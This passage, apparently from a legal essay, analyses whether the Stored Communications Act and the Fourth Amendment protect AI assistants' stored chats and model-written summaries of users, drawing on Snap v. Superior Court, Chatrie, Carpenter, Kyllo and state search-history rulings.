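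The court's reasoning on the ECS provisions was bolder. It accepted that Snap and Meta kept messages partly as backup for their users, but found that because the companies also kept them for profit, this "dual purpose" took the messages outside the act. It reasoned that users who let a company exploit their content do not have the kind of privacy that Congress set out to protect.

The court directed the companies to produce the messages to the trial judge, who would examine them in private and decide whether Pina's defence should have them. It also stressed that its decision did not free the companies to publicise what users had given them, because their contracts with users still applied.

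An AI company that trains on its users' chats under broad terms looks much like Snap. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes OpenAI's argument in August that a user who sued had consented to terms saying that her prompts "may be disclosed to third parties". That is a sensible defence to a privacy claim, but it would also help a lawyer who wants to show that OpenAI doesn't hold prompts solely for storage or processing.

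Pell and Salgado's objections are strongest against the ECS half of the decision. They say that no other court had held anything like it, and that the definition of electronic storage does not make backup the only permitted purpose. Congress wrote "solely" into the RCS provisions, which makes its absence from the ECS provisions stronger evidence for their reading. They also point out that nearly everything a business does is partly for profit. On the court's reasoning, customers' email would lose the act's protection if their email company got permission to scan attachments for malware.

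The RCS half is much easier to defend from the statute's text. If a higher court kept that half and rejected the other, the act might still protect chat histories as backup copies, but it would not protect a company-written summary of the user that depends on the RCS provisions.

Both digital-rights groups and a business lobby opposed the decision. In a *Letter of Amici Curiae* (2024), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy & Technology urged the California Supreme Court to take the case. EFF said that the opinion "dangerously weakens" one of the few federal privacy laws. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) argued that the act applies even where companies can access stored communications for legitimate business purposes. Yamada's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in a California Case With Global Privacy Implications* describes a brief filed against the ruling on behalf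 of the Wikimedia Foundation and groups from Pakistan, India, Canada and the United States.

The American Civil Liberties Union had a harder choice because it cares about both privacy and defendants' rights. In their *Request for Depublication* (2024), the ACLU of Northern California and the national organisation told the court that both were at stake and asked it to depublish the opinion, which would have removed the opinion's value as precedent. They later submitted a brief supporting Snap and Meta (ACLU of Northern California, 2025).

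Pina's lawyers replied that the companies and their supporters had misinterpreted the act. MLex summarised their argument in the headline *Snap, Meta can't shield information because it's digital*. Snap and Meta rejected a claim by defence lawyers and law professors that the act's privacy protections are "ambiguous", according to MLex's *Snap, Meta say defense lawyers, professors misinterpret Stored Communications Act*.

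The defence's best point is about fairness. Police can get a dead man's messages with a warrant, and the person on trial for killing him has no equivalent. Pina argued that applying the act in this way would violate his rights to due process, equal protection and a fair trial, and the Court of Appeal did not need to decide whether he was right. But this is a reason to give defendants an exception, and it doesn't require removing the act's protection from everyone else who uses the same service. Pell and Salgado include a provision for defendants who seek exculpatory content in their proposed rewrite of the statute. (They would also define "processing services" afresh, a sign that the 1986 wording is a shaky basis for covering AI.)

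GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, a case page from an appellate law firm, records that the California Supreme Court granted review on 18 September 2024 and that the parties finished briefing in January 2025. The case was still pending in July 2026. Until the court decides it, the 2024 opinion has at most persuasive value under California's court rules. The court's decision will not bind federal courts, which interpret federal statutes for themselves.

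### The Tumbler Ridge order

A federal judge has since commented on ChatGPT specifically. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims, their families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California over the company's dealings with her. OpenAI asked the court to keep her chat logs sealed, arguing in part that the Stored Communications Act protects them.

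Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused a blanket seal on the conversations on 3 December 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found that the defendants had not "met their burden" of giving specific, compelling reasons for secrecy that outweighed the public's access to court records. She wrote that a blanket seal was especially inappropriate because the press had already reported many of the conversations. She allowed narrow redactions, including for advice on making explosives and other weapons, and set 8 December for the release of the rest. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT.

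Corley's order leaves open whether the act covers ChatGPT. A party that wants to seal court records has to justify the secrecy, so a judge can reject a request because the legal argument is too thin, without deciding that the opposite is true. OpenAI might win the same point in another case with a fuller account of how ChatGPT stores and uses chats. The setting was also unusual, because the logs were already part of a lawsuit and Corley was deciding whether the public could read them, not what process a detective needs to get chats from OpenAI's servers. An order from one trial judge does not bind another.

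The order is still a small piece of evidence against the view that AI companies are obviously covered, because a company with every incentive to prove its status failed to do so. (The prosecutors in *Snap* had similarly complained that Snap and Meta had not produced enough evidence that they were ECS or RCS providers.) Lawyers who want chat logs will certainly quote the line, and the next AI company that relies on the act would be wise to describe its systems in some detail.

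### If the act does not apply

If the act does not cover an AI company's memory data, neither the act's warrant rule for contents nor its 2703(d) rule for other records applies, and a federal prosecutor could send a grand jury subpoena for the pregnancy line. The Court of Appeal in *Snap* thought it unlikely that police would try this with private messages, because federal case law and California's electronic privacy statute generally require a warrant. However, California's statute restrains state and local agencies in California but not the FBI. The federal case law is about communications such as emails, so it may not extend to a company's inferences about its users.

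The act's bar on voluntary disclosure would also no longer apply. Pell and Salgado warn that providers could then sell contents to data brokers or hand them to governments without breaching the act. The court, drawing on an earlier opinion by California's then chief justice, answered that a company known for disclosing its users' communications "would not long survive in the market". That is reassuring only if users find out, and a user who has never seen the summary would struggle to notice that someone had sold it.

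In a divorce or a contract dispute, one side could also demand data directly from the AI company, even about people not involved in the case, and the company could no longer cite the act as a reason to refuse. Pell and Salgado add that the separate crime of breaking into a provider's systems to get stored communications would cover less, because it depends on the same definition of electronic storage. Police would also lose some powers under the act. Snap pointed out that its duties to preserve accounts at police request and to obey orders not to tell users about a demand come from the act, although the court thought that other kinds of court order could serve the same purpose.

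A court could take a less drastic view and decide that an AI company is an RCS but that its users' contents fall outside the act because the company also trains on them. The "solely" limit appears in the provisions on contents, but not in the definition of an RCS or in the rules on non-content records, so those rules would still apply. If the pregnancy line were a non-content record, the government would need a 2703(d) order to get it, and the company could not volunteer it to the police without an exception. If it were contents, the act would not protect it at all. A lawyer for the user might then prefer to argue that the summary is *not* the meaning of the user's messages, the opposite of what the lawyer would argue in any other case.

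If none of the act applied, the Fourth Amendment would still limit what the government can compel, but it does not ordinarily stop a private company from volunteering information. If the company gave the pregnancy line to a detective who had merely asked for it, the user would have to rely on the company's own policy, its contract with her and any other privacy law that applied.

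## Whether the Fourth Amendment protects a summary

If the Fourth Amendment protects a summary such as "probably pregnant, plans to travel in March", a detective needs a warrant to get it, even if the Stored Communications Act requires less. The main obstacle to that protection is the third-party doctrine, under which the Amendment generally doesn't cover information that people voluntarily give to someone else.

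The closest ruling is the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which concerns location records that Google kept about phone users. Whether it extends to a summary depends on the justices' reasoning, which makes sense only in light of the earlier cases.

### From cheques to cell towers

Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, traces the third-party doctrine to an 1878 decision about the post. The Court explained there that the amendment protects a sealed letter in the mail, but not a newspaper or pamphlet that the sender left open to inspection. (Kerr teaches law at Stanford and filed the brief in *Chatrie* in support of the government.)

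In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the government had obtained a man's cancelled cheques and deposit slips from his bank. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them. He had given the information to the bank voluntarily, its employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and he took the risk that the bank would pass it on. Three years later, in *Smith v. Maryland*, the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man had dialled on his landline.

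Applied literally, these two decisions would leave very little online activity protected, because nearly all of it passes through some company's computers. *Warshak*, the 2010 appeals court decision on email, was an important retreat from them. Federal investigators had used a subpoena and a court order under the Stored Communications Act to get about 27,000 of a businessman's emails from his internet provider. The court held that he had a reasonable expectation of privacy in those emails. It compared the provider to the post office and the telephone company, which carry messages to other people, whereas Miller's bank was itself the recipient of the information and needed it for its own business. The court added that a subscriber agreement might be broad enough to defeat a customer's expectation of privacy, for instance if the provider announced that it would audit and monitor his email,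 but this provider's agreement was not that broad. The emails stayed in evidence because the investigators had relied on the statute in good faith.

*Carpenter* (2018) dealt with records that customers do not knowingly send to anyone. A phone creates a record whenever it connects to a cell tower, and carriers keep these records for their own purposes, such as finding weak spots in the network. The Court declined to apply *Miller* for two reasons. Cell-tower records reveal far more than cheques or dialled numbers do, because a phone goes with its owner into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Phone users also don't "share" the records in the ordinary sense, since people can hardly live a modern life without a phone or use one without leaving a trail. The Court called its decision narrow. One carrier had handed over 127 days of records, but the Court held only that getting seven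 days' worth was a search, and it did not decide whether getting records for a shorter period would be.

### The two hours in *Chatrie*

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find the phones that were in a given area at a given time. This one covered a circle with a radius of 150 metres. Google first produced anonymised data on 19 users who had been in the circle within half an hour of the robbery. It then gave the police two hours of movements, inside and outside the circle, for nine of those users, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

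The data came from Location History, a service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres, even when the owner was not using the phone. It could also estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. The government argued that the police had not carried out a search and had got the warrant only as a precaution. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, had agreed. When the full court reheard the case, its judges split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

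On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that the police had carried out a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result through property law. Justices Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented, although Thomas joined only the part of Alito's opinion arguing that the Court should not have taken the case.

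The government argued mainly that two hours of movements reveal little about anyone. Kagan answered that even one trip can be revealing, if it is to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer. In any case, the amendment's protection has never depended on how much the police learn. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has searched the house, and in the Court's leading wiretap case the police had recorded just 18 minutes of conversation. She also thought that limiting the police to a short extract restricts them less than it seems to, because they can choose the extract with hindsight from a database that contains everything. These arguments help the invented user, because seven words taken from months of activity are about as short an extract as a detective could request.

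The government then turned to the third-party doctrine. It argued that nobody can avoid cell-tower records but that Location History was an "optional add-on", which only about a third of Google's account holders had turned on. Kagan replied first on the facts. Google repeatedly prompted people to enable the service and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The prompt did not mention how often Google would record their location or that the government might get the data. Kagan also thought the government's rule unworkable, because judges would have to decide what share of users makes a service unavoidable. (The government's lawyer had suggested at the hearing that 80% would make the case "much closer".)

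Her broadest reason, and the most useful one for people who use assistants, is that a person shares information in the sense that matters only if they want a third party to see or use it. People do not do that "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do", even though almost everything they do on a phone, including sending an email through Gmail, takes some kind of opt-in.

Kagan considered Location History more personal than cell-tower records because people can edit it and consult it as a journal of where they have been. She compared it to "emails, documents, photographs, or calendars", which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are stored on Google's servers. The comparison is not a holding, because the Court did not have to decide anything about email, but five justices took the privacy of stored emails and documents for granted. Until then, the main authority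 for that privacy came from appeals court decisions such as *Warshak* and a 2025 Fifth Circuit ruling on files in a Dropbox account, both of which Kerr cites.

Alito thought *Miller* should have controlled the case. Chatrie had voluntarily given his location to Google, which could use it for targeted advertising, and Google's policies warned users that the company could share the information with law enforcement. In a separate one-paragraph opinion, Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but did not think Chatrie could reasonably expect privacy in data about his public movements that he had voluntarily disclosed.

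The Supreme Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid at each of the three steps, and to reconsider whether the evidence could be admitted because the police had acted in good faith. *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the Court told two other courts to reconsider geofence decisions the next day. The Fourth Circuit scheduled argument in Chatrie's case in October, according to *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (Mealey's, 2026). The headline of *The Fourth Circuit Returns to Chatrie* (Reason, 2 December 2026) describes the appeals court as now "focused on the warrant". The Fourth Circuit's ruling on the warrant cannot undo the Supreme Court's holding that the police carried out a search.

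If a detective gets a summary with a 2703(d) order before any court has required a warrant, the user may win the constitutional argument and still have the summary used against her because the detective acted in good faith. This happened to Warshak with his emails.

### From the messages to the summary

After *Chatrie*, the government would struggle to argue that it can read someone's chats with an assistant without a warrant, because they closely resemble the emails and documents in Kagan's comparison. The government could still argue that the AI company is a recipient like Miller's bank, because a chat goes to the company's own software, while an email provider carries a message to someone else. The user does want the software to use what she types. But Location History had no other recipient either, and neither does a private calendar. Someone who puts an appointment in an online calendar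 wants the software to process it and send a reminder, but doesn't want anybody at Google to know about the appointment.

If the Fourth Amendment protects the chats, there is a fairly simple argument that it also protects the summary, since the model made the summary from them. Otherwise, police who need a warrant to read a year of messages could ask the company for its summary without one.

Alito's dissent offers a partial reply, although he was writing about location. He pointed out that the police never saw Google's Location History files. Google used those files to produce a spreadsheet that "summarized" where people had been. Alito argued that Chatrie did not own the facts in the spreadsheet. He compared the case to one in which Chatrie had written a private memoir and the police asked its proofreader whether Chatrie had been at the credit union during the robbery.

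The majority held that the police had carried out a search even though they received a derived document. That's encouraging for the user, but her summary differs from the spreadsheet. Google made the spreadsheet because the police demanded it, so the police had effectively sent Google to search its users' records. The AI company wrote "probably pregnant" weeks earlier, for its own product, without a government order. A prosecutor could argue that asking for a conclusion the company has already reached is more like questioning the proofreader.

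I don't expect this difference to decide the case, because the carriers in *Carpenter* had also made their records before the police asked for them. The proofreader comparison is flawed too, because the writer chose to show the memoir to a person, but nobody at the AI company may have read the line about the pregnancy.

The user can also argue that the summary reveals more than location does. In *Chatrie* the government played down a single stop at a doctor's office because it "does not in itself identify the reason for the visit". Her summary contains the reason. A detective with a location log has to guess why someone went to a clinic, whereas the model has already made the guess and written it down. (In *Kyllo* and *Carpenter*, the Court also rejected the idea that the police avoid a search when they must draw inferences from what they collect.)

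But sensitivity alone is not enough for Fourth Amendment protection. Alito, quoting an earlier dissent, noted that bank records can show which religious groups people give money to and whether they have seen a psychiatrist, and police still do not need a warrant for those. Plenty of what an assistant remembers is also dull, like the saved fact "Doesn't drive". On Kagan's approach, that should not count against the user, because whether the police have searched does not depend on what they find. By the same logic, it should not matter if the summary is wrong because the woman was asking for her sister.

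The user's best argument may come from the other half of *Carpenter*'s reasoning, which concerns sharing. Miller knew what he had written on his cheques when he gave them to the bank. The hypothetical user cannot have knowingly risked revealing a statement that she never wrote and may not know about. She does not seem unusual, since users in the two audits rarely asked ChatGPT to save anything.

The government would answer that she supplied all the facts behind the summary. If she had told a friend about the nausea and the due dates, she would have taken the risk that the friend would guess and then tell the police. I think this argument works reasonably well for friends but poorly for software. People tell a friend things because they want the friend to know them, and Kagan distinguished that kind of sharing from ordinary use of a phone. The argument would also prove too much, since Chatrie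 had supplied every signal from which Google calculated his position.

How the user turned the feature on may matter more. If memory runs by default, she did even less than Chatrie did. For sensitive topics, however, Claude's users opt in and get a notice of each one saved. A user who has seen twenty such notices cannot easily say, as Chatrie could, that the company failed to tell her what it was recording. She could still use Kagan's broader point that opting in to a feature is an ordinary thing to do. But a judge who wanted to read *Chatrie* narrowly could cite the notices, so a company that informs its users properly might slightly weaken their constitutional claim. That would be perverse, which is a good reason for courts to rely on the broader point.

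### A record the company wrote

A prosecutor would most naturally argue that the company wrote the summary, so it is a business record like the ones in *Miller*. Alito read *Miller* as covering records that a company generates because a customer uses its services.

But authorship does not explain the cases very well. Miller lost even though depositors normally fill in their own cheques and deposit slips. Carpenter won even though the carriers' equipment generated the location records and most customers did not know they existed. The more important question seems to be whether the record documents the customer's dealings with the company or something about her life that the company learned because she used its service. The date she paid for her subscription is like Miller's deposit slips, while the pregnancy line is much closer to the location records in *Carpenter*.

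The company's own use of the data matters less under the Fourth Amendment than it did under the Stored Communications Act in *Snap*. Kagan acknowledged that Google used location records to improve its apps, but still found a search. So the Constitution could protect an assistant's memory from the government even where the company's use of it for training or advertising had taken it outside the statute's protection.

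A prosecutor can also argue that *Chatrie* concerns location only. That describes the holding accurately, and lower courts are free to stop there. *Miller* and *Smith* remain good law. Alito complained in dissent that the majority gave no way to tell which records are protected, and asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. He did not expect the limit to location to last, and wrote that it "might as well be written on the dissolving paper sold in magic shops". Dissenters have an incentive to exaggerate a ruling's reach, but Kagan's main reasons for rejecting the third-party doctrine, which concern opt-ins and ordinary phone use, apply to an assistant with little adjustment. So does her worry about the police going back in time. A memory built over a year lets a detective learn what someone was planning last winter, before anyone suspected her.

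Kerr raised a different difficulty, which is how much control users have over the records. He accepts that people have Fourth Amendment rights in what he calls a "virtual private locker", meaning online storage that they use as their own private space. A Dropbox folder qualifies because, as with a rented storage locker, the customer decides what goes in a space the company owns. Kerr doubted that Location History qualified. Users could switch it on and off, view it and delete records from it, but as he understood the evidence, they could not store anything else there or change where the map showed they had been. He admitted that the evidence was thin and that a broader meaning of "edit" would help Chatrie.

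Kagan did not adopt the locker test, though she mentioned that users could edit their records. If a later court adopted it, some assistants would meet it fairly well. Claude's users can add and rewrite memory entries, which is more control than Kerr thought Location History offered. Anything that ChatGPT's summary page leaves out would meet the test less well. An internal label such as "pregnancy, 0.87" would fail completely if the user could neither see nor change it.

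If the memory page counts as a locker, it does not matter who wrote its contents. Kerr gives the example of a newspaper on a kitchen table. Police who break into the house to read it have carried out a search, even though the owner did not write the newspaper and anyone can buy a copy. The same is true of an inbox, even though other people wrote most of the mail.

The government's best response is probably to compare the summary to an online bank statement. Customers can view their statements in an app, but that does not turn the bank's records into their private papers, so being able to view a summary can't be enough to make it the user's own. The power to change the text is a better test. No bank lets its customers rewrite their statements, and a company that lets the user replace "probably pregnant" with "asking for my sister" is not treating the line as its own record of what happened.

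The Supreme Court rejected the government's version of Kerr's other argument, that *Carpenter* does not help people who voluntarily opt in. His theory of *Carpenter* is still worth considering. He sees the case as an adjustment, in which the Court tightens the rules to keep roughly the old balance when technology greatly expands what the police can learn. He thought Location History had not caused such a shift, partly because a former Google official, Richard Salgado, told him that geofence warrants were little more than "investigative lottery tickets". It's harder to say that assistant memory has not caused one. Before assistants, a detective could question a suspect's friends or look for a diary, but most people had no regularly updated written account of their health, worries and plans held by a company.

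A court that takes *Chatrie*'s reasoning seriously should require a warrant for a summary that the user can see and edit, and I think that outcome is more likely than not. For the hidden label, the odds are closer to even. The label reveals the same thing as the summary, and *Carpenter* protected records that customers never saw. But the user gets no journal or other service from the label, and a judge who wants to limit the protection could reasonably call it the company's own business information.

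### Whose papers and effects

The amendment's text protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". Gorsuch would decide cases by asking whether the government searched one of those things, rather than what privacy people can reasonably expect. He thinks the third-party doctrine is a mistake and doubts that most Americans expect no privacy in records held by their banks, doctors or technology companies.

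His argument in *Chatrie* starts from evidence that "effects" meant personal property when the amendment was adopted. Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete his Location History. The agreement with Google called it "your" information, and Google promised to guard it against unauthorised disclosure. He also drew on Virginia's computer crime statute, which describes computer data as property. He reasoned that letting Google use the data for certain purposes did not make it Google's, just as a diner who hands his keys to a valet does not give away the car. In a brief quoted by Reason (2026), the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had similarly argued that Chatrie "may own" the records under state law and Google's user agreements.

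This reasoning applies easily to the saved fact, which the user stated herself and asked the assistant to keep. It is harder to apply to a text that the company's model wrote about her. A statute that treats computer data as property does not determine who owns a particular sentence on a company's server, and a person ordinarily does not own what others write about her. The subject of an unauthorised biography, for example, has no property interest in the manuscript, even if every fact in it comes from her life.

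A letter from an accountant may be a better comparison than a biography. An accountant's letter to a client about her taxes belongs to the client, while the accountant generally keeps the working notes. An entry on a memory page that the user can open, correct and delete looks something like the letter, particularly if the company keeps it to serve her. A label in a safety or advertising database looks more like the notes. The property argument therefore favours protecting roughly the same records as Kerr's test of control, although Kerr thinks property is the wrong question.

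Alito's objection that nobody owns historical facts applies awkwardly to an inferred summary. "Probably pregnant" is a guess, and the police want the company's particular guess because they do not have the fact. (Alito wrote that part of his dissent for himself alone. Neither Thomas nor Barrett joined it.)

If ownership matters, the terms of service are a natural place to look for it, but lawyers disagree about their legal effect. Kerr considers them irrelevant because private contracts can neither create nor remove Fourth Amendment rights. Gorsuch gives them real weight as evidence of who holds which rights in the data. Kagan did not treat them as decisive. The majority found a search even though Alito had stressed Google's warning that it could share location data with law enforcement. But she wrote that property law naturally influences what people expect to be private, so terms that favour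 the user might help a little even under her approach. *Warshak* left open whether a sufficiently intrusive agreement could defeat the user's claim.

Under Gorsuch's approach, the wording of a company's terms could matter quite a lot for a summary. If the terms give users ownership of the model's "output", a court would have to decide whether that includes a note the model wrote for later use and never displayed. If the terms reserve "insights" or "derived data" to the company, the user loses one of the main supports Chatrie had. Kerr's position seems right to me here. The company drafts the terms and can change them, few people read them, and it would be strange for a clause written to settle who may train on the data to also settle whether the police need a warrant.

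The property argument could still decide a case. Kagan had exactly five votes. If one of those justices thought a company-written summary was too different from a location log, the user would need Gorsuch's vote, and he would probably first ask whose property the summary was. He wrote only for himself in *Chatrie*. Harper (2026), in *Judicial Conservatives Mostly AWOL in Chatrie*, found "more to lament" than to celebrate in the decision, mostly because other justices passed up the chance to improve Fourth Amendment law.

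## How courts have treated other derived data

Courts have ruled on heat readings, search histories, aerial photographs, electricity use and automatic file matches. None of these is a sentence about someone's life written by a company's model, but each mattered mainly because of what someone could infer from it. The judges had to decide whether that affected the data's legal protection.

### Inference by the police

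In 1991 a federal agent, William Elliott, suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in his Oregon home. Growing it indoors usually takes strong lamps, which give off heat, so agents parked across the street and pointed a thermal imager at the house. The scan showed that the garage roof and one wall were warmer than the rest of the building. Elliott used the scan, some tips and Kyllo's electricity bills to get a warrant, and found more than 100 plants.

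In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the four dissenting Supreme Court justices thought that the scan was not a search, because the imager recorded only heat on the outside of the house and the agents inferred anything they learned about the inside. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, answered that even a radar that could see through walls would produce an image that somebody had to interpret. He also pointed to an earlier case in which the Court had found a search when police inferred from a beeper's signal that a can of ether was inside a house.

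The government made a similar argument in *Carpenter*. It said the cell-tower records were too imprecise to put Carpenter at the scene of a robbery, since they placed him only within an area ranging from one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. Chief Justice Roberts replied that the Court had already rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search". The police could combine the records with other information to work out where Carpenter had been, and the prosecutor had relied on them in closing argument.

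These rulings help the hypothetical user protect her messages. If a detective obtains her questions about nausea, due dates and buses, the government cannot defend itself by arguing that none of them mentions a pregnancy.

In a footnote, however, Scalia conceded to the dissenters that an inference alone is not a search. The agents needed a warrant for the measurement, not for the inferences they drew from it. A detective who lawfully holds a year of chats can therefore draw any conclusion from them, and nothing in *Kyllo* suggests that using a language model to do so would change that.

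### Inference by the company

When a company stores an inferred summary, it has already drawn a conclusion about the user before the police get involved. The Fourth Amendment does not restrain private companies, so a model that writes "probably pregnant" is not conducting a search, however intrusive the inference is. A court can review only what the police did to obtain the summary.

*Kyllo* therefore helps the user answer the objection that the police obtained a mere inference, but she still has to show that they intruded on something the Fourth Amendment protects. Kyllo relied on his house and Carpenter on his movements, whereas she would have to rely on her chats or on the summary itself. If a neighbour with a thermal camera had noticed the hot roof and told the police, Kyllo would have lost. A company that volunteers a summary is in much the same position as that neighbour, but a company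 that hands one over under subpoena is not.

In his *Chatrie* dissent, Alito imagined a travel agency that keeps a detailed chronicle of a customer's trips, both to advise him and to develop its own business. Such a chronicle closely resembles assistant memory. Alito wrote that under nineteenth-century law, a grand jury could have subpoenaed it and the customer could not have objected. He may be right about the history, but the majority refused to return to a rule that demands for documents are never searches.

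The location records in *Chatrie* were also a company's inferences. As the Supreme Court described the system, Google's software estimated a phone's location by combining signals from Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth beacons, cell sites, GPS and IP addresses. The data that Google gives the police in such cases generally includes an estimate of each point's accuracy, so it resembles an entry such as "pregnancy, 0.87", which also pairs a software inference with a measure of confidence. None of the nine justices argued that the use of estimates made a difference.

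This is the best answer, though not a complete one, to the view that *Kyllo* and *Carpenter* stop helping once the company draws the inference. A coordinate is an estimate of where Chatrie was, while the label is a conclusion about why a woman asked certain questions. The label is therefore more revealing, but it is also less like a record of something she did, and Kagan stressed that Location History served its users as a journal.

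### Search histories in Colorado and Pennsylvania

A search history is closer to a chat than a heat reading is, and state supreme courts have disagreed about it.

The Colorado Supreme Court's *Colorado v. Seymour* (2023) began with an arson that killed five people in a Denver house in August 2020. After two months and at least 23 warrants, the police had no suspects. They guessed that the culprits had looked up the address, and asked Google who had searched for it in the 15 days before the fire. Google refused two versions of the warrant because they would have revealed names or locations. It complied with a third, producing a spreadsheet that listed 61 searches by eight accounts but not the account owners' names. The police eventually charged Gavin Seymour and two others.

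Justice William Hood, writing for four of the seven justices, held that Seymour had a reasonable expectation of privacy in his search history under the Colorado constitution. Hood did not find the same right in the Fourth Amendment, because of the third-party doctrine. But Colorado's courts had rejected that doctrine for bank records in 1980 and for telephone records in 1983.

Hood also found that Seymour had a possessory interest in the history under both constitutions. Under Google's terms, users own their content, and a Google policy specialist testified that this includes their searches. The police seized the data when they copied it, because copying interfered with Seymour's right to keep others out. The court assumed without deciding that the warrant was defective, but still let the prosecution use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

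The privacy half of the decision applies well to an inferred summary. Hood protected searches because they may indicate someone's interest in a religion or research into a sensitive medical condition. He was worried about what a reader could conclude from the list of searches, so it would be strange to protect the list but not the conclusions. He also thought it made no difference that the police first saw the searches next to IP addresses rather than names. That reasoning should help protect a label or an embedding that a company stores under an account number.

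One part of the reasoning fits AI companies less well. To show that Seymour actually expected privacy, Hood noted that Google takes strict measures to stop unauthorised people, including its own staff and contractors, from seeing user data. But Google tells Gemini users that human reviewers read some chats. A prosecutor in Denver would certainly raise this, although Hood said that this part of the test is not decisive.

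The possessory interest is harder to extend. Hood limited it to Google accounts and Google's own terms. The testimony was about what users had searched for, not the inferences Google's software generated from those searches. Gorsuch cited the case in *Chatrie* to show that states treat digital data as property, so the idea has a supporter on the US Supreme Court, but he didn't apply it to text that a company wrote either.

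An older Colorado case may be more useful to the user. In *Tattered Cover* (2002), the police wanted a bookshop's record of what a customer had bought. Although the shop had made the record for its own business, the Colorado Supreme Court held that it was entitled to a hearing before the police carried out a warrant for the record, so that a judge could weigh their need for it against the harm to free expression. Hood relied on the case to hold that courts must be especially exact with warrants for search histories. A profile of what someone has been asking an assistant about looks a lot like a record of what she has been reading.

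So in Colorado the state could not rely solely on the fact that the company wrote the summary, because companies also write bank and sales records. This state constitutional law would not bind a federal prosecutor in Denver.

Pennsylvania's highest court considered the same kind of warrant in December 2025. A man had abducted and raped a woman in rural Pennsylvania in July 2016. The state police asked Google who had searched for her name or address in the week before the attack. Google identified fourteen IP addresses, one of which led police to John Kurtz. A jury convicted him of crimes against several victims, and he received a sentence of 59 to 280 years.

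Kerr (2025), in *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?*, reports that three justices, in an opinion by Justice David Wecht, found that neither the Fourth Amendment nor the state constitution protects such searches. Another justice would have agreed if she had needed to decide the point. The court set no precedent on the question because three of seven votes is not a majority.

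Chief Justice Debra Todd (2025), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. John Edward Kurtz*, upheld the conviction on a different ground. She thought the police had shown probable cause for the warrant they obtained. She added that a state statute appeared to require a warrant in any case. Her reading of the statute may matter more to users in Pennsylvania than the constitutional argument, at least where the police want the text of recent searches or chats.

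Justice Christine Donohue (2025) dissented. By her account, Wecht accepted that people cannot do without the internet but considered a search engine merely convenient. She thought this was "divorced from reality", since the internet is of little use without search. She also objected that the court had refused since 1979 to apply the federal rule on bank records to the state constitution. In her view, the stored searches, taken together, provide "a virtual current biography of the user". An assistant with memory writes such a biography itself and keeps it up to date, so nobody has to piece it together from individual searches.

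### What *Chatrie* leaves of *Kurtz*

*Chatrie* came six months later and badly weakens Wecht's Fourth Amendment reasoning. He had distinguished between needing the internet and choosing a particular service on it. Kagan rejected that kind of feature-by-feature approach, and if Location History is ordinary to use, Google Search surely is too.

Some of *Kurtz* may survive because Kagan's holding covers location, and Alito wrote that Google search histories still fall "squarely within the third-party doctrine". The majority did not contradict him. Kagan also wrote throughout about what people do on phones, so a judge could treat a desktop search differently. That distinction would be hard to defend, since the same history holds searches from both devices.

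The US Supreme Court does not interpret Pennsylvania's constitution, so *Chatrie* does not affect the half of Wecht's opinion that interprets it. But Pennsylvania's police must also follow the Fourth Amendment, however narrowly courts read the state constitution.

A judge who wants to confine *Chatrie* to location can still cite Wecht. Hood also listed several federal decisions that went against people like Seymour, but they offer limited support because most concerned IP addresses and account details, not the words anyone had typed. On search terms, and by extension chats, Kagan's reasoning now seems much stronger than Wecht's.

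### Dots in Baltimore, meters in Naperville

In 2020 a contractor flew planes over Baltimore for the city's police and photographed about 90% of the city every second during daylight. Each person appeared as a single dot and couldn't be recognised from the pictures alone, but analysts could follow a dot from a shooting to a house and then use street cameras and licence-plate readers to identify the person.

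In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the full Fourth Circuit held, eight to seven, that the police conducted a search when they accessed a collection of aerial photographs of the city. A single photograph revealed almost nothing, but the collection let the police deduce a great deal from the whole of a person's movements.

An inferred summary is also built from many small pieces, so a user's lawyer would naturally cite the case. The user may seldom need the argument, because each of her chats has a good claim to protection on its own, and after *Chatrie* the amount of data matters less. The argument is most useful for a line such as "works nights" that the software derived from login times, which the police can get with a subpoena. She could argue that a year of logins reveals a pattern that no single login does.

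That would stretch the decision quite far. The Fourth Circuit was dealing with physical movements, and the contractor had gathered the pictures for the police from the start. Most courts would probably let the government obtain the login times and work out the pattern itself.

*Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018) concerned data from electricity meters. Naperville, an Illinois city that runs its own electricity utility, replaced meters that staff read once a month with ones that recorded each home's use every 15 minutes. Residents could not refuse the new meters, and the city kept the readings for up to three years. Appliances draw power in distinctive patterns, so someone with a library of those patterns can work out which appliances a household has and when people use them.

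Nobody claimed that the city had done this, but the Seventh Circuit still held that collecting the readings was a search, because they could reveal what happened inside a home. It also refused to apply the third-party doctrine, since residents had no real choice about sharing the data.

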